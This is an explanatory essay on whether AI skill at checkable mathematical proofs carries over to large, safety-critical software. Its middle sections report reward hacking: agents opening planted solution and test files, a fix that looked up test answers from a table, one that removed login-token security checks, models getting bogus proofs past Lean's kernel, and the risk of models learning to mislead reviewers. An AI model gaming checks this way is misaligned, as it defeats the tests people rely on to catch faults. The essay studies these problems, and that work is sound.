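# Does AI skill at compact, checkable tasks carry over to large systems where correctness is critical?

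## What compact tasks and large systems each demand

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now prove theorems, including some that had been open for decades, and write and change software. Both kinds of work used to require trained people, and both involve long chains of exact symbols in which one error can invalidate the whole result. But a mathematical conjecture usually fits on a page together with everything it assumes, while the correctness of a component in an aircraft, an infusion pump or a payment network can depend on facts in other components, in old documents, or in the memory of an engineer who has since left. Researchers disagree about whether success at theorems predicts reliability in such systems, which matters to anyone who wants to use AI on safety-critical software.

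A *compact task* is one whose full statement and all relevant assumptions fit in one place and whose result a machine can check. A *large-system task* is one whose correct result depends on assumptions held in many components, documents or people. *Transfer* means that skill gained or shown on one kind of task raises performance on another kind.

### Scope, difficulty and where the assumptions are

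Gu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering*, sort programming tasks by three measures. *Scope* is how much of the codebase (a product's entire source code) the task changes, from a single function, through a self-contained unit such as a file, to an entire project. *Logical complexity* is how much reasoning the task takes, from very little for a program that stores and retrieves records to a great deal for cracking a cipher. Gu and colleagues grade *level of human intervention* by the AI's autonomy, which makes the scale confusing. "High" means the AI leads the work and turns to a person only when it has to, or for a final check. "Low" means a person keeps control and hands the AI small pieces.

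Scope and logical complexity don't always rise together. When Gu and colleagues rated the coding benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) of early 2025 on both, the benchmarks with the hardest reasoning asked for single functions, while those that covered whole projects, such as SWE-bench, needed only low to medium reasoning.

Neither scale fully captures the difference between a compact task and a large-system task, though. A proof can run to hundreds of pages and still answer a compact question, while a small change to a program can depend on a requirement that nobody wrote down. Gu and colleagues describe a case from astropy, a Python library for astronomers, in which a user asked for a way to load data from another file format. Developers who add a format customarily write code both to read it and to write it, but the request did not mention this. The AI models that attempted the task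 wrote only the code to read the format, which met the request as written. Those models are now old, so the case doesn't show what current models can do, but it does illustrate a requirement that exists only in a project's customs.

### Specifications, proofs and what a proof takes for granted

A *specification* is a precise statement of what a program must do. For a sorting program, it must require that no item in the output is larger than the next and that the output contains the same items as the input. Without the second requirement, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy the specification.

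*Formal verification* is a machine-checked proof that a model of a program satisfies a specification. Gu and colleagues distinguish full functional verification, where the specification covers everything the program should do, from property verification, where it covers a few chosen points, for example that the program always finishes or never reads outside its own memory. They think the main difficulty of full verification is writing a complete specification.

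A *proof assistant* is software, such as Lean, Rocq, Isabelle or HOL Light, that checks a proof and accepts it only if every step follows. In Lean, a core program called the kernel makes the final check. The result does not depend on who or what wrote the proof, so mathematicians can accept a proof from a language model they would not otherwise trust.

Every proof has a *trusted base*, which is everything that must be assumed correct for the proof to hold. For software, this includes the hardware model and any unverified code. In mathematics, it can be very small. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a benchmark of 68 open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. A program called Comparator checks each submission. It requires the theorem to be identical to a trusted copy, rejects any axiom beyond Lean's standard three, and replays the whole proof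 through Lean's kernel. Adamczewski and Bloom list what must still be trusted: the kernel, Comparator itself, and the sandbox that isolates it.

People also have to confirm that the formal statement is a *faithful formalization*, which means the same as the informal claim or real program it stands for. No kernel can certify that. Bloom read each of the 18 statements that software had translated into Lean for the benchmark. One person could do this because each statement was short and Bloom knew the subject.

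### The loop of proposing, checking and repairing

AI systems seldom write a correct formal proof on the first attempt. In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately simple version of the method most such systems use. A language model, the proposer, receives the theorem and writes a proof in Lean. If the code does not compile, the proposer receives the error messages. If it compiles but contains "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step, the proposer receives the exact statement it still has to prove. Once no gaps remain, a second language model checks that the proposer has not altered the theorem or used a trick to avoid proving it. After a failed attempt, a memory module keeps notes on it and the cycle starts again.

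Requena and colleagues tested which parts of the system mattered by running it on 100 randomly chosen problems from a collection based on the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition. They compared repeated independent attempts by the same model with attempts that built on the checker's feedback. Feedback gave the largest gain, followed by memory, while tools for searching Lean's library of known results helped less.

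The loop is simple enough to run by hand. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, a mathematics blog post, Cook describes pasting Lean's error messages back to Anthropic's model Claude and offering no other help. Formulas for rotations in space took four rounds. A theorem about partial fractions took eleven, and the result still had five gaps marked "sorry". The automated agent in *OEIS Open* (2026), which works on conjectures about number sequences, usually stops at a spending cap of $50 per conjecture if it has not settled the question. The method also works on programs, and *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026) applies it to software proofs in Rocq, returning the state of the proof at the point of failure along with the error. The method can expose a badly stated theorem, as when agents in *CompCert4Lean* (2026) constructed a counterexample that revealed missing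 assumptions.

All of this depends on the checker producing error messages that are relevant to the actual fault. If no check covers an assumption, the loop provides no feedback when that assumption is wrong.

### How strong AI is at compact tasks

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without bound in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a fluid that starts at rest can break down this way under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model, working in parallel, found the proof 88 hours after the first agents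 started. People gave some direction by assigning versions of the problem to separate groups of agents and passing useful ideas between groups. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the agents could also build on a strategy Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed.

GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI has since released, then translated the proof into Lean and verified it in 17 hours. Cook compares that with an old rule of thumb that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 working hours. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, the 166-page paper would have needed 40 × 20 × 166 = 132,800 hours of human work. The factor of 20 is a guess, but the gap would still be very large with a much smaller one. The Lean files are public, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out,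 so anyone can rerun the check instead of trusting OpenAI about the mathematics.

FrontierMath Tier 4 gives a broader sample. Its 43 problems come mostly from professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each asks for a final answer rather than a proof, so a program scores the answers automatically against an answer key. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 97.6%, which fits 40 correct answers on the 41 problems that are not public. The best score in July 2025 was about 5%. The research group Epoch AI runs the benchmark, and its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to part of it.

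### A sensor, a cache and an alarm

An invented example shows what a large-system task adds. A plant handles a toxic gas. Its safety document requires a siren within 10 seconds of the concentration passing 50 parts per million (ppm). Three programmers each write one module:

- The sensor module measures the gas and returns the concentration at that moment.
- The cache module sits between the sensor and the alarm. It stores a reading and hands out that same reading for 60 seconds, then asks the sensor for a new one. Its programmer wanted to spare the sensor, which wears out with constant use.
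- The alarm module asks the cache for the concentration once a second and sounds the siren at once if the number is above 50.

At 12:00:00 the cache stores a gas reading of 12 ppm. At 12:00:10 a seal fails and the concentration jumps to 400 ppm, but the alarm module keeps reading 12 ppm from the cache. The ventilation clears the gas at 12:00:50. The cache doesn't fetch a new reading until 12:01:00, when the concentration is 15 ppm, so the siren never sounds.

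Every module passes its tests. The sensor's tests compare its readings with gas samples of known strength. The cache's tests move a simulated clock forward by 59 seconds and check that the cache returns the old reading, then move it one more second and check for a new one, so they require the behaviour that kept the siren silent. The alarm's tests replace the cache with a stand-in that supplies readings of 49 and then 51, and check that the siren sounds only at 51. The stand-in's readings have no age, so these tests don't cover what happens when the alarm receives an old one.

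The alarm programmer wrongly assumed that each number is the current concentration. Suppose the cache keeps a reading for *A* seconds. In the worst case, the gas passes 50 ppm just after a measurement, and the siren does not sound until the next one, almost *A* seconds later. The plant's rule therefore requires *A* ≤ 10, but the cache has *A* = 60.

Neither more testing nor a proof of any one module would have found this. "Whenever the number received is above 50, the siren sounds" is a true theorem about the alarm module, and a proof assistant would accept it. But the theorem does not cover the number's age, and the alarm module cannot check it because the number arrives without a time attached. The inequality needs one figure from the cache and another from the safety document, and no module contains both. Even a test of all three modules together can pass if the tester happens to release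 the gas before the first reading.

On the scales of Gu and colleagues, this task has project-level scope and almost no logical complexity, the reverse of a hard theorem with a short statement. The hard part is knowing that the 60 and the 10 belong together, since anyone who sees them side by side will spot the problem. The fix also requires some outside knowledge, because a shorter cache time wears out the sensor and someone has to decide whether that wear is acceptable for the plant.

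### Once, how often, and who would notice

Claims about what AI can do tend to mix three questions: whether a system can do a task once, how often it fails, and whether anyone would notice the failure.

The Navier–Stokes proof shows only that AI could produce it once. Similarly, the common claim that AI has solved every Tier 4 problem means only that each problem has been solved at least once. The claim combines successes across different models and runs, as henry (2026) explains in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The 97.6% figure measures something different.

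*Reliability* is the probability that a system works without failure over a stated period or number of uses, under stated conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that announced solutions to open problems are "a numerator without a denominator", because nobody publishes the failures. They gave a pre-release GPT-6 Astra one attempt at each of their 68 problems, with a budget of $300 per problem, and it resolved two. Further attempts, many with larger budgets, brought the total to five. The model resolved one of the five in all six attempts and another in all four, but two others in only one of three attempts each.

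Those failures did no harm, because Comparator let no false proof through. When a checker catches every failure, even a 3% success rate can be useful, because attempts can be repeated. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 1/3 and five attempts, that chance is 87%, and the checker identifies the successful attempt. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since 172 attempts on 56 other problems all failed. The same formula gives the chance of at least one hidden fault after *n* changes to a large system, if each change independently has a probability *q* of introducing a fault that nobody detects. With *q* = 2.4%, chosen only to match the share of Tier 4 that GPT-6 Astra missed, the chance reaches 91% after 100 changes. A 97.6% success rate can therefore be dangerous when nothing catches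 the failures.

Errors in mathematics can also go unnoticed when no kernel checks the work. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, yet in June 2026, after the benchmark had been in use for 19 months, Epoch AI released a revision that addressed errors in 42% of them, correcting 135 problems and removing 12. According to henry, the audit began after OpenAI found more mistakes than expected while testing its own models.

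## The case that skill at proofs carries over

Several people who build or use proof tools expect AI's skill with theorems to carry over to large software systems. They argue that reasoning ability is mostly general, that a proof checker makes a model's mistakes harmless, that the correctness of a program is itself a theorem, and that a machine can read far more code at once than an engineer. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

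### Reasoning as a general ability

If a model proves theorems because it reasons well in general, the same skill should help wherever careful reasoning matters. Leo de Moura, the creator of Lean, takes this view in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), where he describes rigorous reasoning as "one discipline, whether applied to prime numbers or protocol correctness".

An early trial at Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods, gives this some support. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes how, in 2025, a researcher there who wanted help with Lean installed some models trained to prove individual theorems. They didn't help much, because proving a stated theorem was only one of five jobs. The others were choosing the concepts, expressing them in Lean, splitting large theorems into smaller ones, and working out why Lean had rejected something.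 One theorem turned out to be false because of a data type chosen much earlier, and fixing it meant rewriting several definitions and proofs.

The researcher then tried using Claude Code to formalize a 2009 paper on programs that run several threads at once. Claude Code is a *coding agent*, a language model that reads files, runs tools and edits code over many steps. It wrote a plan and worked through it in stages, stating each theorem first and proving it later, while the researcher acted as project manager and wrote almost no Lean. This produced 2,535 lines and covered about half the plan. Anthropic had not designed or marketed Claude Code as a theorem prover, so Galois credits its success to more general abilities such as planning, breaking up tasks, software engineering and ordinary mathematics.

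That is good evidence for a general ability, but the transfer was from software engineering to proofs, and the question here is about the reverse. The specialised models are evidence against a simple version of the argument, because their skill at single theorems did not carry over to a whole project in the same language. That failure matters less now that general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra also do the hard mathematics.

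### Errors that cost time and not correctness

For decades the main objection to formal verification was its cost. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) gives the example of seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware). As of 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C code, and proving them correct had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof in Isabelle. That is 23 lines of proof and half a working day for each line of code. For most systems, the expected cost of bugs was lower than the cost of proving there were none, and users bore much of the cost of bugs anyway.

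Kleppmann expects language models to change this because their fabrications do little harm in proof writing. If a model invents a false step, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. In an interview with Lorica, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026), de Moura adds that Lean users can export a proof and run it through several independent checkers, two of which have their own correctness proofs.

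A proof checker matters more as systems grow. Suppose a verification has 100 *proof obligations*, the separate statements it has to prove, and a model proves each one correctly with probability 0.9 per attempt. Without a checker, the chance that all 100 first attempts are correct is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. With a checker, the model repeats only the failed attempts, so the whole job takes about 111 attempts on average (100/0.9) and ends with no invalid proofs. Doubling the number of obligations doubles the expected work with a checker, but reduces the chance of getting everything right without one to about 1 in 1.4 billion. The calculation assumes that every obligation is true and that the model is able to prove it. It doesn't account for errors in the system's specification.

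This reasoning has already changed some minds in industry. The trading firm Jane Street had for 25 years considered formal methods too expensive for nearly all its software, but in June 2026 it announced that it was building a formal methods team. Coding agents had lowered the cost of proofs. They had also made proofs more useful, because agents produce a lot of code that is overcomplicated or breaks rules the rest of the codebase relies on, and people spend a lot of time reviewing it. Jane Street's programmers had also seen agents do better when the programming language ruled out a whole class of error. The firm still finds that models need human guidance through a complex proof.

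ARIA, a British government research funder, is paying for a direct test. Its *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* offers £20 million to teams that use AI and formal methods on critical software in eight-week sprints. The premise, quoted in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), is that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) goes further. Its author, who worked alone with a fleet of AI agents, concludes that at AI speed verification stops being an overhead and becomes necessary for productivity. The paper doesn't claim that this way of working would succeed for other researchers, and its author, a formal methods specialist since the 1980s, is not a typical user.

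The Galois trial also showed that Lean can accept a definition that means the wrong thing. The agent occasionally wrote such a definition because it had misunderstood a concept. It recorded the misunderstanding in comments and later relied on them. These mistakes were rare, but they took so long to undo that the researcher thought the project had probably gone slower than it would have by hand. More than 60% of the Lean code consisted of definitions, where this can happen, rather than theorems. Newer models may well make fewer of these mistakes, but Lean still can't catch them.

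Kleppmann accepts this point and expects the difficulty to shift to writing specifications. That still takes expertise, but Kleppmann considers it far quicker than writing the proof by hand, and thinks AI could help by translating between formal and ordinary language. The translation might lose some meaning, which Kleppmann calls "a manageable risk". That is a guess, and much of the disagreement about transfer is about whether it's right.

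### Programs as mathematical objects

Once a program has a specification, "this program is correct" is a mathematical statement that someone can prove or refute. On this view, software verification is a branch of mathematics, a subject AI is already good at.

De Moura's main example is zlib, a compression library in wide use. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude convert it to Lean with little human guidance and no special tools. Claude first wrote a readable Lean version, which then passed the library's existing tests. Next came the proofs, and the most important one says that for any data smaller than 1,024³ bytes (about a gigabyte) and any compression level,

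decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

Testing could not cover every such file. The size limit exists only because it made the proof easier for Claude, and de Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed it. The last step, a faster version proved to match the readable one, was still in progress when de Moura wrote about it in February 2026.

The equation would hold even if the compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged, which would save no space. The old test suite is therefore still important, because it checks that the Lean code behaves like zlib.

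Proofs of this kind seem to hold up in practice. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the results of *fuzzing* a Lean-verified program, or running it on huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail. The 105 million runs found no memory errors in the application code, but they did find two bugs in parts that the proofs did not cover.

Where no specification exists, de Moura suggests writing a slow program so simple that it is obviously correct, and using that as the specification. AI then writes a fast version and proves that the two are equivalent. Keystone, a project described in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, takes a similar approach to the software that runs language models for many users at once. Its researchers want to prove that a heavily optimised program still computes the intended function.

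De Moura's most ambitious claim is that modules proved correct against a shared specification are also correct "by construction" when combined. Modules that have only passed their own tests can still fail together, as the gas alarm's did. The advantage of proofs should grow with the size of the system.

The alarm is a good test of De Moura's prediction that wrong assumptions turn up as obligations nobody can prove. Suppose the cache's specification guarantees that a reading is at most 60 seconds old, and the alarm's specification requires readings at most 10 seconds old. To connect the two modules, someone has to prove that every reading at most 60 seconds old is also at most 10 seconds old. A reading could be 59 seconds old, so the proof fails and the programmers learn about the conflict before any gas leaks. But this works only if the alarm's specification mentions the age of a reading,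 because otherwise the proof would succeed.

De Moura wants to extend this method to a *verified stack*, the basic software that nearly everything else runs on. The stack would include cryptography, core libraries, storage engines such as SQLite, code that handles network messages, and compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions. Engineers would first verify existing code and later rebuild each layer in Lean with its proofs included. Anyone who built on a verified layer would inherit its guarantees. Earlier projects such as seL4 and CompCert, a verified C compiler, showed that verified layers are possible, but they took expert teams years.

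De Moura admits that zlib is an easy case. It does one thing at a time and has a clear written standard, unlike a database or a system spread over many computers. Some evidence comes from harder cases. Veil, a tool built on Lean, has verified protocols that let many computers agree on a result, including one called Rabia. In the process, Veil's developers found an inconsistency that two other tools had missed in an earlier formal verification of Rabia. The scale of AI verification has also grown quickly since February. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) reports that by October, Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

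### Reading more code than a person can

A large-system task starts to look like a compact one if everything a component depends on is written down and a model can take it all in at once. An engineer who changes a plant's alarm module may never open the cache module, let alone the safety document, but a model can read all three together.

A second Galois project tried this on a small scale. In C, programmers manage memory by hand, and functions often depend on unwritten agreements about which of them may use a piece of memory and which must release it. *Escaping Isla Nublar* describes CNnotator, a tool that asks a language model to write these agreements as formal annotations. CNnotator gives the model the entire project so the model can work out how functions depend on each other. Another tool then sets up memory as the annotation describes, runs the function, and checks at every stage that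 it handles memory correctly. If the check fails, the model can try again.

OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, annotated 28 of 31 functions on its first attempt and 30 within three attempts. The older GPT-4o annotated 65% on its first attempt. These results are impressive for a tool that an intern built in one summer, but the sample is small, and language models wrote some of the functions. The check was a form of testing, not a proof. Galois doesn't report how the same models did without seeing the rest of the project, so it's hard to know how much that context helped.

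*Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a more ambitious attempt, in which agents study a codebase, write specifications for it and prove theorems about it with almost no human labour. The agents produced more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems across three real codebases. The number of theorems doesn't mean much by itself, since many true statements about a program are trivial. The agents also found real bugs in a drone's autopilot, which is more persuasive.

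Reading everything helps only with assumptions that exist as text, though, and some exist only in an engineer's memory.

### What this view predicts

If general reasoning ability drives performance in both mathematics and software, any gap between the two sets of scores should close within a few model generations, even on tasks whose requirements are scattered. People who think mathematics is a misleading guide expect a gap to remain on those tasks, while those who think everything depends on written specifications expect it to close only on tasks that have them.

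Scores on verified programming have risen fast. *Can We Secure AI with Formal Methods?* reports that models went from 68% to 96% in one year on a test of proving programs correct in Dafny, a language built for verification. It also reports results on a harder task, in which models write both the program and its proof from a formal specification. They succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for the language Rust) and 27% in Lean.

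The problem sets differed between languages, so the comparison is rough, but such a wide spread suggests that success depends heavily on the tool as well as on reasoning. The result also counts somewhat against de Moura's argument that AI learns little from automatic solvers that only return pass or fail, since Dafny relies on an automatic solver and these models did best with it.

The Dafny gains fit the prediction, but they can't distinguish it from rival predictions because all of these problems came with a written specification. The gap between mathematics and software scores can also disappear simply because neither can exceed 100%, which partly explains why GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 is close to the 96% in Dafny. A strong correlation between the two kinds of scores wouldn't settle the matter either, since they can rise together and stay far apart. A better test would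 follow successive models on software tasks that are still hard for them, where the requirements are spread across several components and documents and nobody has collected them into one specification.

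## The case that mathematics is a misleading guide

Mathematics may simply be the field where AI's mistakes are easiest to catch. That is the core of Jay Kruer's *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, an essay from September 2026, written soon after OpenAI published its proof. The essay also covers the prospects of AI companies, but its argument about transfer comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

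1. A famous open theorem has three advantages. Mathematicians have examined its statement for decades, a large Lean library already defines the objects it mentions, and experts have hardened the checker against false proofs.
2. Most other work has none of these.
3. Models do well only on tasks close to the ones they trained on. Small changes to a task lead to failure or to *reward hacking*, which means satisfying a measure of success without doing what the measure is supposed to capture.
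4. Only a rigorous specification solves reward hacking, and writing one can cost more than writing the program.
5. Without a specification, the best safeguard is human review, which can't keep up with the volume that models produce.

*Conclusion:* success at theorems is no reason to expect a model to work reliably without supervision in most other fields.

Of Kruer's claims, only the one about nearby tasks concerns skill. The others concern whether anyone can tell if the work is right. Kruer could therefore be wrong about what models can do and still be right that no model should work on an infusion pump unsupervised.

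Mathematicians can check proofs with Lean, but most software teams have no comparable check. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on closely related problems, published three results that Lean had verified. They held back a fourth because Lean had not finished checking it, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Kruer notes, however, that bugs in Lean's kernel have let models get bogus proofs accepted.

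### Training on answers that a program can check

The claim about nearby tasks depends on how developers train models. A model first learns to imitate text. Developers then apply *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If a program computes the score, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on such training, describes the idea as checking the model's final result but not the steps that led to it.

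Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem and two reach the right answer. Each right answer scores 1 and each wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. A common training method subtracts that average from each score, leaving +0.75 for the right answers and −0.25 for the wrong ones (most versions then rescale these numbers). Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, without anyone having to show the model a solution. If all eight attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore describes the main difficulty as searching a huge space of answers when rewards are rare.

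This method needs an enormous number of attempts, which favours tasks with quick checks. A check that takes five seconds gives 17,280 results a day on one machine. If a design fault only shows after a month of operation, one installation gives 12 results a year.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei generalizes this into a rule that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The most verifiable tasks have solutions that everyone agrees on, fast checks that can run in parallel, scores that closely track quality, and a way to rank solutions. Wei expects AI to end up with a "jagged edge", much smarter at verifiable tasks than at others. The main evidence is that AI has solved most popular benchmarks, nearly all of which are easy to check. But as Wei also says, a benchmark that was hard to check would struggle to become popular, so there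 are few scores for hard-to-check tasks.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 5,000 competition mathematics problems. Its score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, rose from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the training included almost no programming. This gain is hard to reconcile with the idea that training helps only on a "small neighborhood" of similar tasks. But HumanEval tasks are also compact, so the result doesn't show whether the skill carries over to large systems. Training on ordinary chat requests, with another model scoring the replies, raised the HumanEval score almost as much, to 82.3%, so the mathematics may not have caused the gain.

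The same model's score on open-ended conversation rose from 4.3% to 29.9% after the mathematics training, compared with 61.2% after the chat training. Mathematics training therefore improved work that no program can check, but by much less than chat training did. The model had only 4 billion parameters, and the test measured conversation rather than engineering, so I'd treat this as at most a hint about frontier models.

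### How training rewards the wrong thing

The gas alarm's tests use only two readings, 49 and 51 ppm. A program that sounds the siren only when the reading is exactly 51 ppm passes both tests. It would stay silent at 400 ppm, but it would earn the same reward in training as a correct alarm.

Faults like this do get into training data. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined public data used to train a coding model. The model's developers had kept only the attempted bug fixes that passed the tests. Rajan compared 873 of these fixes with the correct ones by running both, and 19.4% gave a different answer on a case the bug report described. Most of those differences were harmless or unclear, but Claude Opus 5.5 judged 6.9% of the 873 fixes to be wrong. Estimates from other model reviews ranged from 6.4% to 10.5%, and no person checked the labels.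 One of the wrong fixes detected the test's random numbers and looked up the expected answers in a table. Another removed security checks from a service that issues login tokens.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that models that learned to cheat in a simple arithmetic game also cheated on coding benchmarks outside their training. This complicates the claim that models generalise poorly.

To measure how often finished models take shortcuts, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, planted a folder with the solution and the tests in the workspace of 89 programming tasks. They recorded how often each model's agent opened those files under different instructions:

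| Model | No warning | "Avoid unintended solutions" | "Do not open solution or test files" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% |

(The instructions are paraphrased.)

The precise rule worked far better than the vague one, which supports Kruer, but designers can only write such a rule for a loophole they already know about. The size of the problem is uncertain. These models are no longer the newest, and Roth and colleagues found that four models cheated on 78–100% of tasks in one other benchmark and at most 2% in another. Opening a file left in the workspace is also a fairly mild offence. In one run with no warning, Claude Opus 5 told the user what it had read and offered to redo the work without it.

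Kruer's claim that only rigorous specification can solve the problem looks too strong. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, a Chinese model developer, describes adding two safeguards to training: an AI judge that filtered out tasks with unclear instructions or unsuitable tests, and a monitor that watched for suspicious actions. Across three benchmarks, the share of tasks that the model solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share it solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. These gains didn't require a complete specification. The Qwen Team still doesn't consider the problem solved, because it expects stronger models to find ways around any fixed check. Program size may also make the problem worse. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found that the largest gaps between visible and hidden test scores grew with the size of the program.

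### The price of a specification

Writing a rigorous specification requires knowing both the field and how to write specifications, and Kruer thinks very few people in most fields know both. The specification also usually has to be revised, because engineers keep discovering requirements it missed while they build the product.

Kruer's main example is chip design. Kruer says that, anecdotally, a typical processor project has about three specification and validation engineers for every designer, and that 5 to 1 is not unheard of. The higher figure comes from Siemens' *Part 8*, an instalment of its report on a 2022 industry survey. *Part 8* gives 5 to 1 as "not unusual" for processors, but the average across most kinds of chip was about 1 to 1.

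Designers spent 49% of their own time on verification. If verification engineers did nothing else, then even at the average ratio, verification took (1 + 0.49)/2, or about 75%, of the two groups' combined time. At 5 verification engineers per designer, the share would be (5 + 0.49)/6, or about 92%, assuming processor designers divide their time the same way.

This isn't a clean measure of the effort specifications require, though. Siemens found that verification engineers spend more time debugging than on any other activity, and AI may reduce that time without anyone writing a better specification. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification*, which reports on a 2026 survey of 604 participants, already lists debugging among the leading uses of AI in the field. Of those surveyed, 82.8% used AI beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated into their verification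 work.

The results of all this effort support Kruer's side better than the staffing ratio does. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents on chip projects reported success with their first manufactured version, down from 14.4% in 2024. Siemens warns against blaming any single cause. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes how a product can fail even when a block is correct and its formal properties pass. Such failures, like the gas alarm's, can come from interactions between parts that different teams own, and sometimes nobody states the relevant assumption until engineers first try to run the chip.

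That is a problem for part of Kruer's conclusion, which allows fully autonomous AI in three kinds of firm: those where failures do little damage, those with narrow tasks and existing guardrails, and those that already pay for rigorous specification and validation, such as chip designers. If 95% of chip respondents miss first-time success despite paying for this work, the spending alone can't make unsupervised AI safe.

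### The understanding that code leaves out

Writing code has become much cheaper, but Ewerlöf (2026), a veteran developer, says in *Coding is NOT solved* that most of the cost of running software lies in maintenance, reliability, security and coping with growth. In Ewerlöf's view, code is a by-product of working out what a system should do. The people who do that work come to understand the system, and they need that understanding later to predict how it will behave and to repair it when it fails.

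The code for the gas alarm's cache contains the number 60 but not the programmer's reason for choosing it. An engineer who finds that the siren stays silent could change 60 to 5 and pass every alarm test without knowing that this wears out the sensor.

Human teams also lose this kind of knowledge when someone leaves without writing it down, and an AI that records its reasons might lose less of it. Ewerlöf acknowledges relying partly on personal experience, and the essay doesn't measure how much understanding a team loses by using AI. Ewerlöf also argues that AI cannot be accountable because it cannot suffer a fine or a prison sentence. That may be a good reason to keep a person in charge, but it would apply equally to an AI that never made a mistake, so it doesn't bear on whether skill at compact tasks carries over to large systems.

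Ewerlöf thinks people don't need to read the code for personal tools, prototypes and throwaway automation, where mistakes do little harm, but do need to read it for aviation, healthcare and power plants. Between these extremes, how much people should read depends on how many people a failure would affect, whether it would spread, and how soon someone would notice.

But reading is slow. threedots.tech's *The bottleneck isn't writing code anymore. It's understanding it* describes a feature that seemed simple but grew to 50,000 lines. At an assumed 300 lines an hour, one engineer would need about 167 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work, to read it. ezyang (2026) points out in *Read Less, Steer More* that reviewers were already scarce before AI.

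Kruer adds that reviewers miss things even when they look, citing the backdoor an attacker slipped into the compression tool xz and the deliberately flawed changes University of Minnesota researchers submitted to Linux. In both cases, people set out to deceive the reviewers. A model might learn to mislead reviewers without planning to if its training rewarded whatever they approved.

### A cost that fell within weeks

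Some specifications are stable enough to write once, such as a formal description of the instructions a family of processors must carry out. Kruer called the cost of verifying designs against these specifications "insurmountable with current technology". A few weeks later, Claude's proofs about the compiled code of 123 libraries appeared. These proofs concern software, not processor designs, so they don't directly refute Kruer's claim, but they suggest it is probably wrong.

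The Ethereum Foundation describes a closer case, SP1, which is a virtual machine (a processor that exists only as software) whose rules are supposed to match RISC-V, a public instruction set. Lean proofs now show that some of those rules implement the corresponding instructions in a formal RISC-V specification. The proofs cover part of a virtual machine, not a physical chip, and relying on them means trusting the tools that translated the rules and the specification into Lean.

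A field without a mature library is also at less of a disadvantage than Kruer assumed if AI can supply the missing groundwork on a large scale. Anthropic reports that Claude produced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, largely on its own, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems along the way. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard considers such AI-written proofs robust enough for others to build on.

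Proofs also reduce the amount that people have to read. zkSecurity, a security firm, gives the example of a short specification followed by 20 lines of "cryptic code" that only Lean needs to check, so a reviewer can concentrate on the specification. Cook expects proofs to work well outside mathematics, for instance to show that a set of security policies is consistent or that an automated contract can't exceed a maximum liability. Cook thinks such problems are easier than formalizing research mathematics.

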